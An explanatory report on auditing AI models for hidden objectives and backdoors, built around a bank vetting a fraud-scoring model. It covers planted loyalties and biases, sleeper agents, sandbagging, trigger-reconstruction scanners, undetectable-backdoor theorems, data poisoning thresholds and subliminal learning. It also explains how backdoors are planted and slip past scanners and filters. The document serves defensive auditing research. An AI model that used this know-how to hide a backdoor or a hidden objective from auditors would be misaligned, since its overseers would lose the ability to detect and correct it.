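| 5 | Both the condition and the politician | Confirmation, not a search |

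Each rate comes from 30 answers, and by the rule of three, zero detections in 30 are compatible with a true rate as high as about 10%. But across seven models, five methods and the first three levels, Lamerton and Roger got no detections in 3,150 answers. The 17% at level 4 came from asking one model direct questions, and most other combinations of model and method scored far lower. For three models whose training data contained a larger share of ordinary conversations, no method exceeded 3.3%, or one answer in 30.

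Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an adaptive auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, but it did little better. Its scores for the loyal models were largely indistinguishable from those for untouched models until level 5. Inspecting the training data worked better than any of these methods.

An auditor with a shortlist of possible beneficiaries can make progress by comparing how often loyalty to each is detected. When Lamerton and Roger gave the static methods full information about one of the models, the methods detected loyalty in 18% of answers. When the researchers replaced the politician in the prompts with each of four others, the rate was 4% to 8%. The difference is evidence of whom the model favours, but finding it takes many tests. Testing every combination of 50 possible beneficiaries and 20 possible conditions, with 20 Petri conversations for each, would take 20,000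 conversations.

The bank's search might take less work, since its model returns a number rather than a conversation. The bank could start with the firms that would gain most from lenient scores, but it would still have to think of the right firm and the right condition. Lamerton and Roger did not test white-box tools, which they expect might do better.

### Planted bias in clinical models

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, October 2026) reports audits of 163 models that answer medical questions, all built on the small open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers had given each model one bias. Of the 163 models, 61 tended to choose low doses for Asian patients, 59 tended to diagnose women with rheumatoid arthritis, and 43 favoured aggressive treatment for young patients.

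The setting was more realistic than AuditBench in that the auditor, an AI model, knew only that the model it was auditing might be biased. The auditor began with ten of the audited model's answers, three of them to cases with the relevant kind of patient, and could then write its own cases. Another AI model scored the auditor's final description of the bias from 1 to 5.

The auditor was best at finding the racial bias and worst at finding the age bias, which the models' written reasoning helps explain. When models with the racial bias gave biased answers, their reasoning explicitly relied on race 79% of the time. The figure was 44% for gender and 9% for age. Across the models, the auditor tended to do better when the reasoning mentioned the bias more often (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 would be perfect).

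White-box tools were most useful where the auditor already did well. Wang and colleagues tried sparse autoencoders, honesty steering and the Jacobian lens, which reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculation (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). All three tools improved the scores for race. For one model, the lens showed words such as "Asians" and "ethnicity" near "minimal" and "smaller". From this, the auditor recognised that the model was giving doses that were too low, and its average score rose from 3.44 to 4.44.

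Steering lowered the average score on age by 0.21. In one case the steered model mentioned lithium, a drug that was not in the patient's record. The auditor spent an entire run looking for a link between bipolar disorder and lithium, and it did not test the patient's age in any of its steered runs on that model.

Some of these failures were the auditor's fault. Without white-box tools, it used an average of only 3.4 of its 15 available turns before giving a verdict. A hospital could test far more systematically by running paired tests like the bank's on a few hundred cases, changing only the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. These tests would work well for familiar categories of bias, but much less well for a bias that nobody had thought to check.

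### What the success rates leave out

AuditBench instructed its investigator to identify a planted behaviour, so the investigator did not have to determine whether there was one. The bank's auditor would not know whether there was one, and would have to decide when to stop looking and call the model clean. The clinical audits allowed a verdict of "clean", but all 163 models were biased, so that verdict was always wrong.

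Allowing ten guesses also makes the results look better than they are. A run with one correct guess and nine wrong ones counts as a success, but an auditor who sent a vendor ten accusations, nine of them false, would not seem reliable. Ten guesses are reasonable if guessing is only the first stage. The bank can then easily use pairs of payments to test a specific guess, such as that the model favours payments to a named firm, but it has nothing definite to test if the guess is vague, such as that the model sometimes acts against its users' interests.

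It is also unclear how well artificial behaviours represent real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity, which may make their models easier to audit than one whose unwanted behaviour arose more diffusely. Wang and colleagues found that planting a behaviour can also damage a model's general abilities, and that this damage is related to how much auditors can find, though the direction varied. Models with the racial bias revealed more about it if they had kept more of their medical accuracy, while those with the gender bias revealed less if they had kept more of their conversational quality. No simple correction would turn a success rate on artificial models into one for real models.

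The largest gap is the lack of a false-alarm rate. All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, so the success rates of 35.5%, 58.0% and 59% do not show how often the same investigator would report one in a model that has none.

Evidence on false alarms from other studies is patchy. The static methods Lamerton and Roger used raised none on three untouched models after a person checked every answer the automatic judge flagged, but these methods also found very little. When Petri was given full information about the supposed loyalty, it drew loyal-looking output from the smallest untouched model in 70% of conversations, compared with 40% for the loyal model of the same size.

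Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that their adapter has a high false positive rate. A model that lacks the behaviours they trained the adapter on tends to report them anyway. For sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, two models that did sandbag reported something like it in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that did not. These rates are per answer, not per audit, and the AuditBench models each had some other planted behaviour.

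The false alarm rate matters a great deal when few models are corrupt. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models on the market have a hidden objective, and that an audit flags 60% of these and 10% of the clean models. The 60% is close to the best AuditBench results, and the other two numbers are invented. The audit would flag 6 of the 10 corrupt models and 99 of the 990 clean ones. About 6% of the 105 flagged models would have a hidden objective, so a bank that rejected every flagged model would mostly reject honest vendors.

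A pass would provide only modest reassurance. Four of the 895 models that passed would have a hidden objective, so the risk would fall from 1% to about 0.45%. If the audit found only 22% of hidden objectives, as on the hardest AuditBench models, the risk after a pass would fall only to about 0.87%.

Better tools could improve both rates, and Anthropic has reason to want them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects models' outputs and written reasoning to reveal less as the models become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Some of Anthropic's production monitors are already based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that these tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.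 Anthropic can use them with full access to its models' weights and training data, and the bank's auditors could expect much less access.

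## Searching a model's weights for backdoors

None of the behaviours that AuditBench's investigator had to find depended on a secret phrase. An auditor who suspects a backdoor triggered by such a phrase, and who has white-box access, can use a scanner. This program analyses a model's weights, or its internal activity as it runs, and scores how likely the model is to contain a backdoor.

Much of the evidence on scanners comes from TrojAI, a programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. As Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, research teams submitted scanners, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology ran them on models the teams had not seen, some clean and some with backdoors. The programme came to rank scanners by AUC, the probability that a scanner scores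 a randomly chosen backdoored model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

The main approaches differ in what they require and what they take for granted.

| Approach | What the auditor needs besides the suspect model | What it assumes about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the trigger | Some ordinary inputs and a lot of computing time | A short, fixed trigger has a strong effect |
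| Training a classifier on other models | Many similar models, each known to be clean or backdoored | It marks the weights as the known backdoors do |
| Comparing the model with its base | The base model's weights | Someone added it during fine-tuning |
| Probing internal activity | Examples of normal and unwanted behaviour | The trigger is present in an input while the probe is running |

### Reconstructing the trigger

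Guessing a trigger blindly can take thousands of years, but an auditor who holds the weights can calculate which way to search. In this method, called trigger inversion, the auditor starts with ordinary inputs, such as payments that the bank's model correctly flags as fraudulent, and adds a placeholder to each. The auditor then calculates how a small change to the placeholder would move the model's output towards approval, makes that change, and repeats. Training uses the same kind of calculation, but to adjust the weights rather than the input. If the placeholder turns into a short string that gets most of the fraudulent payments approved, the auditor has a candidate trigger.

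Text is harder to search than images because no word lies halfway between "invoice" and "refund". PICCOLO, a TrojAI scanner, replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary and adjusts the mixture. It then checks how strongly the model responds to the words with the most weight in the mixture. On 3,839 text-processing models, about half of them backdoored, its AUC was about 0.9.

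BAIT, another TrojAI scanner, reconstructs the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence tends to follow each word of that sentence with the next, even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to a range of ordinary prompts, as a possible first word of the response, and checks whether the model completes the same sentence after every prompt. Its average AUC on 125 language models was 0.98, and it scored 1.00 in TrojAI's April 2024 round. But BAIT needs the response to be unusual, so it would not suit a backdoor that makes a fraud model give a thief's payment a low risk score, because the model already gives low scores to millions of honest payments.

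*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's scanner, which needs only the model's files. The scanner exploits language models' tendency to memorise the training examples that gave them a backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their poisoned training examples, trigger included.
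2. It searches the outputs for strings of characters that keep recurring.
3. It places pieces of those strings in front of ordinary prompts and scores each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would otherwise have been.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and measures whether any of them substantially changes the model's behaviour.

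Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had learned to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 21%.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different words could also activate the backdoors it studied. Even phrases that fail to activate a backdoor can give an auditor a clue about the trigger. When the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched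 Finetuning* (2026) was tried on a model whose trigger contained the word "DEPLOYMENT", it ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them activated the backdoor.

Rival teams' results are hard to compare. On three families of models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that BAIT detected between 43% and 92% of backdoors, while Microsoft's scanner, which they developed, detected between 67% and 100%. They concluded that BAIT did worse on their models than its developers had reported. Microsoft's scanner could also do worse when other researchers test it on their own backdoors.

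The bank would also have to adapt Microsoft's scanner. Its last step needs a way to measure bad behaviour. For insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that finds security flaws, but the bank could count how many obviously fraudulent payments get low scores when a candidate string is present. The first step could be a bigger obstacle, because the model cannot reproduce its training examples if the vendor has replaced its text output with a single number.

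Some backdoors have no fixed phrase to reconstruct. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on cleaning backdoored models, describes backdoors that need several triggers at once and others that respond to a topic, a writing style or a grammatical structure. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested mainly fixed triggers, and they acknowledge that an attacker could train a model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger.

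### Learning from other models

An auditor can train a classifier to recognise backdoored models from their weights. The auditor collects many models known to be clean or backdoored and reduces the weights of each to summary numbers, such as the average, extremes and spread within each layer. The classifier learns which patterns in these numbers are associated with backdoors, and the auditor then applies it to the suspect model. This is quick and doesn't require running the suspect model.

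The results varied widely between tasks, and sometimes between rounds of the same task. One such scanner in TrojAI had an AUC of 0.99 in one round of malware-detection models and 0.72 in another. It scored 0.95 on models that answer questions about a text and 0.75 on models that find objects in images, where the best trigger inversion method scored 0.93. When Reese and colleagues kept the data and trigger type the same, detection tended to get worse as models grew. Larger models leave more room to spread a backdoor over many small changes, but the researchers caution that other differences between the models also affected the comparison.

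Scanners also tended to learn the peculiarities of one test. One team's entry did well on TrojAI's third round but poorly on the rounds before and after it, though all three used image classifiers. Some teams' later entries transferred better. The bank would need a library of clean and backdoored fraud models built like its own, and could not assume that a thief's backdoor would resemble those in the library.

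The search is easier if the auditor has the base model. Subtracting the base model's weights from the vendor's leaves only what fine-tuning changed, which is a much smaller signal to search for oddities. In TrojAI's question-answering round, this subtraction raised the AUC of a simple classifier from 0.90 to 0.97. In a harder object-detection round, the classifier stayed close to chance with or without subtraction. The bank's vendor has also changed the weights for legitimate reasons, so a large difference is not suspicious in itself. If the upstream developer put the backdoor in the base model, subtraction removes much of the evidence.

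A classifier's result is also difficult to act on. The bank gets a probability, which the vendor can dispute, but no trigger to demonstrate on test payments.

### Probes on internal activity

In 2024, before either Microsoft's scanner or the final TrojAI report, MacDiarmid and colleagues published a promising result on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave well until a trigger appears. They recorded a model's internal activity on contrasting pairs of prompts and used the difference to define a direction. A probe then measured how far the activity on a new prompt lay along that direction. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such probes detected with an AUC above 0.99 that a model was about to misbehave, even when the contrasting prompts were generic and did not contain the trigger.

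Later work found that the result depends on how the model learned the backdoor. Reese and colleagues trained probes on 40 language models, using examples with and without the trigger. With the best layer chosen for each backdoor, the average AUC was 0.935. The average was 0.998 when the unwanted response came immediately after the trigger in training, and 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later in the text.

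The bank cannot use a probe to decide whether a model is safe to buy, because the probe gives a signal only when an input contains the trigger. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same limit with another internal sign, an unusual focus on the trigger's tokens, which appeared in backdoored models only when the trigger was present. The bank could instead run a probe on live payments to try to catch the thief's first attempt, but the probe would need a very low false alarm rate. At 0.1%, ten million legitimate payments a year would produce 10,000 false alarms.

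Finding where a model recognises a trigger may not reveal what makes it misbehave. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that made models switch from English to French or German. Features from sparse autoencoders separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly, but those features did not necessarily control the switch. In a question-answering model, Reese and colleagues knew the trigger was the word "playfully" but could not establish that their autoencoders had learned a feature for the backdoor.

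### What the detection rates leave out

A scanner with a high AUC can still have a serious false alarm problem. Suppose a scanner ranks 5% of clean models above every backdoored model and the other 95% below. Its AUC is 0.95, but it cannot flag any backdoored model without also flagging that 5%. In the earlier example of a market with 10 corrupt models in 1,000, it could catch all 10 only by also flagging about 50 models from honest vendors. Another scanner with the same AUC might miss one backdoor in twenty and raise no false alarms. The bank needs to know both error rates at the threshold it would use.

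Most tests also use backdoors that work nearly every time. TrojAI admitted a backdoored language model to its April 2024 round only if every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' scanners reached an AUC of 1.00 on those models. Reese and colleagues then tried the four scanners on less reliable backdoors in a set of 12 models. The results varied greatly, and the worst was close to guessing. Results were more reassuring in an earlier round, where the AUC of a typical scanner fell by less than 0.05 on question-answering models with less reliable backdoors. Less reliable backdoors matter to the bank because a thief who can submit thousands of payments does not need each one to succeed.

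Some false alarms point to real weaknesses. A clean image model may learn to associate cows with grass, so that a patch of grass changes its answer much as a trigger would. Reese and colleagues call such accidental shortcuts "natural trojans" and found them to be a persistent source of false alarms. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that benign failures can resemble backdoor behaviour. If a scanner found a phrase that got fraudulent payments approved, the bank would have to fix the model whether or not anyone had planted the phrase. The finding alone would not justify accusing the vendor.

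### The limit on any scanner

Some backdoors may be undetectable by any scanner, and statistics can be used to quantify this limit. Training uses random numbers, so training without a backdoor can produce many different sets of weights, some more probable than others. Training that plants a backdoor also has a range of possible results, with its own probabilities. A scanner has to determine from the weights which process produced them.

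Call the set of weights that a scanner flags A. Its false alarm rate is the probability that honest training produces weights in A, written P_clean(A). Its detection rate is the probability that the backdooring process does so, P_backdoor(A). The total variation distance, d, is the largest gap between these two probabilities that any choice of A could produce. For every scanner, therefore,

P_backdoor(A) − P_clean(A) ≤ d

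and so

detection rate ≤ false alarm rate + d

If the distance is 0.05 and the bank accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, no scanner can detect more than 10% of the backdoored models. In the same market of 1,000 models, a scanner would flag about 50 clean models and, on average, at most one backdoored model. A flagged model would have about a 2% chance of being backdoored, compared with 1% before the scan. A pass would reduce the risk only from 1% to about 0.95%. More computing power could not improve these figures, because the 10% limit applies to every possible method of classifying weights as suspicious or not.

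The same inequality applies to backdoors that scanners do find. If the 88% detection rate and the lack of false alarms in Microsoft's test held up in larger samples, the distance for those backdoors would be at least 0.88, so they would be far from undetectable. But the distance depends on how the attacker trains the model, which the bank does not know.

### What the undetectability theorems cover

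Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of undetectable backdoor by what the tester can see. A backdoor is **black-box undetectable** if no efficient tester who can only query the model can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is **white-box undetectable** if the same is true of a tester who has the model's complete description, including every weight. An efficient tester is one whose computing time does not grow impractically fast as the model gets larger.

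*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can give any classifier a backdoor that no efficient test can detect by querying the model, and can give certain simple networks one that no efficient test can detect even with access to the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proved that a trainer can backdoor a class of deeper networks while keeping the weights statistically close to honestly trained ones, which limits even a tester with unlimited computing power.

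The theorems differ in the networks they cover and in what the backdoor lets its owner do.

| Result | Networks covered | Assumption | What the owner of the backdoor can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist | Change the model's decision on any input by altering the input slightly |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, white-box | Two types with a single hidden layer of random features | Certain problems about lattices or networks of points are hard to solve | The same |
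| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deeper networks with a fixed random first layer | None for undetectability; hard lattice problems for the claim that outsiders cannot do the same | Produce different inputs that the model treats as almost identical |

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for loan decisions. The company could plant a backdoor and then charge applicants to learn which small change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, would guarantee approval. The bank's tests would find nothing wrong. The black-box theorem covers any such classifier, so the bank cannot rule out this kind of backdoor through queries alone, however many it runs. An auditor who can read the weights might still find it.

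The theorem of Bogdanov and colleagues has three conditions. The network's first layer must multiply the inputs by a fixed table of random numbers and produce fewer outputs than it received. In the remaining layers, a small change in the input must produce only a limited change in the output, and a small change in the output must correspond to only a limited change in the input. The inputs must also be whole numbers within a fixed range. The statistical distance shrinks as the first layer compresses its inputs more. If n inputs become m outputs, the distance is roughly proportional to √(m/n), apart from slowly growing factors.

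These results rule out a scanner that works on every model. On the networks in the theorems, such a scanner would have to either exceed a statistical limit or efficiently solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be intractable. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under their assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". This is right as a statement about all classifiers, but the TrojAI results show that many particular backdoors are detectable. An auditor could also read the network's design, see that it has a fixed random first layer, and advise the bank to refuse it or to check how the vendor chose the random numbers.

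The theorems show that a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in certain networks. They are not evidence that anyone has done so, or that ordinary language models contain such backdoors. Developers of ordinary language models also train the first layer along with the rest, and nothing keeps the later layers within the limits that Bogdanov and colleagues require. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 extension of the earlier theorems to language models, but it depends on a form of program obfuscation that is far too inefficient for practical use, and it requires even the honest models to contain obfuscated circuits.

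The theorems also concern a trainer who controls the random numbers used in training, not an outsider who plants text on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues think data poisoning would probably leave detectable statistical traces. For the bank, the theorems therefore apply to attacks by the vendor, the upstream developer and their insiders.

An undetectable backdoor does not always give its owner an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the secret key could fool the model more effectively than the backdoor's owner. Their own backdoor gives its owner only a limited advantage. A thief could alter a payment record without changing the score much, but the altered record would also have to look like a real payment, and the theorem does not guarantee that it would.

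Ordinary language models could still contain backdoors that scanners miss, even though the theorems do not directly cover these models. Scanners have succeeded mostly against fixed triggers that researchers planted with known methods, and a skilled trainer might hide a different kind of backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor might still be able to disable it by adding random noise to each input, so that a carefully chosen alteration no longer has its effect. In the loan example, the bank might randomly vary the last digits of the amount before the model sees it. Goldwasser and colleagues find that this defence depends on the bank knowing how large the attacker's alterations are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that needs larger alterations, and enough noise to stop those might make the model useless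 for honest applicants.

Further training might also remove a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their black-box backdoors can survive it. Ordinary safety training can also leave a language model's backdoor in place. Reese and colleagues describe work on sleeper agents in which training against examples of bad behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a more specialised method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training. This improved removal without knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models tested.

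Several TrojAI teams tried more drastic ways to remove backdoors. One, called selective amnesia, retrains the model on clean inputs with random answers until it loses both the backdoor and its ability to do its task, then retrains it on the task with a small set of correct examples. The bank could try this itself, using its labelled past payments. Another method, trained on 288 other networks, half of them backdoored, corrects an image classifier's internal activity as it runs. It reduced the success rate of triggers to 7% while keeping accuracy on clean images at 96%.

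Language models proved more difficult. Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard that scored each entry on how much it weakened the backdoors and how much general ability it preserved. Triggers still worked 66% of the time under the best-scoring entry. The entry that weakened the backdoors most cut this to 41%, but it also reduced the models' average score on a multiple-choice knowledge test to 25%, about what guessing would achieve.

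TrojAI could calculate these percentages because its evaluators knew the triggers. The bank would not know them, so it could measure how much accuracy the model lost in treatment but not whether the backdoor was gone. It could plant a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and test whether the treatment removed it. Success would be good evidence that the treatment removes backdoors that work in the same way, but much weaker evidence that it removes one that a thief had designed to be different. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) builds on a related idea, using internal mechanisms that a known backdoor shares with unknown ones.

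## Supplier records and checks on training data

If an auditor cannot tell from a model's weights whether it is safe, the auditor can ask how its makers produced those weights. The upstream developer and the bank's vendor could each have kept records of their work and checked their data before training on it.

### From the base model to the bank

The vendor probably found a model card alongside the base model. In it, the developer describes the model's intended uses, limitations and known risks. An AI bill of materials is more structured and lists what went into a model, such as datasets, software and hardware. The idea comes from ordinary software, where regulators already require such inventories for some medical devices. A dataset manifest lists the files in a training set, with the location and hash of each.

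A cryptographic hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. The widely used SHA-256 scheme produces a hash of 64 characters, however large the file. Changing one of a model's billions of weights gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. To sign a file, the vendor processes its hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this file.

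| Record | What a check can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What the supplier has put in writing about the model | Whether the account is complete or true |
| AI bill of materials | Which components the supplier declares | Whether it left any out |
| Dataset manifest | Whether the data files an auditor receives match the list | Whether the supplier trained on them, and whether they are harmless |
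| Hash | Whether two files are identical | Who made the file and how the model behaves |
| Digital signature | Who released the file, and that nobody has changed it since | Whether the training was benign and the accompanying records true |

In *Unpacking AI's black box*, an article for the software company Red Hat, Grác and Ukrop describe a technique for changing a single fact in a model. An attacker might use it to make one company always pass anti-money-laundering checks, and Grác and Ukrop knew of no method for detecting such an edit. The bank would still find out before installing the file if an intruder had edited the model after the vendor signed it, because the hash would no longer match. But the signature would be valid if an insider had made the edit before the vendor signed the model.

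Conventional software has the same weakness. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders placed malicious code in one company's update process, and the code reached thousands of companies and the US government. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) therefore calls for suppliers to sign a record of how they made a file as well as what it contains. The record lists the tools and steps, so an investigator can look for the one that went wrong.

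C2PA, an industry coalition that sets standards for recording where digital files come from, has adapted its scheme to AI. Under its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, the record for a fine-tuned model has two "ingredients", the base model and the fine-tuning dataset, and each can have its own hash. The bank could compare the recorded hash of the base model with the hash of the file that model's developer published. But a vendor could sign a record that names the wrong base model. Grác and Ukrop suggest comparing the two models' weights. Fine-tuning normally changes a model's early layers very little, so large differences in those layers would be a reason to doubt the declared base model.

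If the vendor hosts the model, the bank has no file to hash. Banerjee and Aarne propose regular checks that the model in use matches an approved reference copy, ideally through hardware that the operator cannot easily override. These checks do not work during training because the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed copy to compare. A developer could instead save the weights, data and settings at every step, but Banerjee and Aarne expect this would take an impractical amount of storage.

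### The state of the standards

Grác and Ukrop, whose article is undated, found no broadly adopted standard for AI bills of materials. One format, which extends the software inventory standard SPDX, has a field for the energy used in training but none for the number of calculations used, which some European legislation regulates. The research organisation Mitre was leading work on a second, more complex format but had not settled its fields. Even when a developer supplies a bill of materials, they write, most users cannot check it against what the developer shipped.

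Details such as the hardware, the software versions and the amount of computation are often available only during training, so a supplier that starts its records afterwards may have to reconstruct them. The records also need protection from tampering. C2PA points out that files in version 2.3 of SPDX have no signature, so an attacker who replaces a component could also replace the hash listed for it.

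Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, offered developers a way to sign their models, but in April 2024 Chaudhuri and colleagues reported that few used it, probably because managing the keys was laborious and slowed uploads. Auditors have since begun to ask for signatures. Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), they verify that a provider signs its weights and tracks versions, review dataset licences and contracts with data suppliers, and compare the provider's list of models with its logs of training jobs. This last check is particularly useful because engineers keep such logs for their own work, so an undeclared training run might show up in them, although a determined insider could alter the logs as well.

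### How much poison is enough

An auditor can use records to decide which data to examine, but the harmful part may be tiny. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, designed to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. They saw no successful attack with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

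The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in all. That was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison. If an attacker instead needs a fixed number of documents, larger models become easier targets, because developers collect more text from more places while the attacker's task stays the same.

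The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when Souly and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

It is less clear how far these results apply to more useful attacks. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally add. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model from English to German. More complicated behaviour may also need more data. When Lamerton and Roger trained a model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, it did so every time after 896 examples. Their attempt to train in a secret loyalty needed about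 60,000 conversations, and the result was still less reliable. Making a fraud model approve any payment that contains a certain phrase is much closer to the fixed reply than to the secret loyalty.

Reading a sample of the data would probably not reveal an attack of this size. Suppose the vendor's fine-tuning set contains a million payments and an insider has poisoned 250 of them. An auditor who reads 1,000 payments at random has about a 22% chance of seeing at least one poisoned payment. By the rule of three, the auditor would have to read about 12,000 to have a 95% chance, and would still have to recognise the poisoned payment.

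### A filter that catches 99.9%

Developers filter pre-training text automatically, and Banerjee and Aarne calculated how accurate such a filter would have to be. They imagined a model with 5 trillion weights, similar to public estimates for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and used a common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per weight:

5 trillion × 20 = 100 trillion tokens

They took the poison needed to be 250 documents of 1,150 tokens, or 287,500 tokens. A filter that catches 99.9% of poison lets one token in a thousand through, so the attacker has to plant a thousand times as much:

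287,500 ÷ 0.001 = 287.5 million tokens

That is 0.00029% of the corpus.

| Poison the filter catches | Documents the attacker must plant | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 0.00000029% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 0.00029% |

Filtering looks more useful when judged by the number of documents an attacker must plant than by the percentages, which make it look nearly useless. Planting 250,000 documents is much harder than planting 250, and may be beyond one person working alone, though not obviously beyond a state. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia.

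The calculation is for a model with 5 trillion weights, nearly 400 times as large as the largest that Souly and colleagues trained, and nobody has shown that 250 documents would still be enough at that size. Souly and colleagues' documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, which is longer than Banerjee and Aarne assumed. At that length, the attacker would need 420 million tokens, or 0.00042% of the corpus.

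A more doubtful assumption is that every poisoned document has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through. An attacker who knows how the filter works could write 250 documents that all pass, while one who doesn't might plant 250,000 similar documents and lose them all. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to keep their filters secret, even from most of their own staff, and to check the filters for tampering by regularly testing them with known malicious samples.

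They also assume that the filter never discards clean text, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If it removed 1% of clean text, the developer would lose a trillion tokens. A stricter filter would catch more poison but would probably discard more clean text, making the model less capable.

### Using an AI model to read the data

The vendor's fine-tuning data is small enough for an AI model to read in full. Lamerton and Roger tested an AI model's ability to review the data they had used to train secret loyalties into models. They mixed poisoned conversations with ordinary ones in three proportions, drew 100 conversations at random from each mix, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning each one was from 1 to 5.

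| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations rated 5 | How many of these were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

Lamerton and Roger call this reliable identification and point out that a single flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. The counts are too small to support much more than that, because one out of three is statistically compatible with a true proportion from about 1% to 91%.

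They also measured only how many of the top-rated conversations were poisoned, not how many of the poisoned ones got the top rating. A sample of 100 conversations from the first mix should contain 12 or 13 poisoned ones, so more than half of those probably received a lower rating. In each sample, two harmless conversations got the top rating, a false alarm rate of about 2%. If these rates held for a million conversations, 250 of them poisoned, an auditor would have to find about 100 poisoned conversations among 20,000 false alarms.

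The poison in this experiment was also easy to spot, because it showed an assistant encouraging extreme acts. In the bank's case, the poison might be a few hundred fraudulent payments labelled as legitimate, with nothing alarming in the wording of the records. The auditor would have to compare the labels with an independent source, such as the bank's own record of which payments customers later disputed.

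### Data that looks harmless

Training data can pass on an unwanted trait even when no single example contains anything wrong. In subliminal learning, which researchers first reported in 2025, one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything else, then fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it sometimes chooses cats.

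The instruction to love cats slightly changes how likely the teacher is to write each number. No single list looks odd, but the small differences accumulate over 10,000 lists. Training pushes the student to reproduce these differences, and it can do so by becoming more like a model given the instruction, including in its preference for cats.

Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. It was strongest when they trained a moderate number of added weights (a method called LoRA) and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the same instructions as in training, but in only 12.9% with none.

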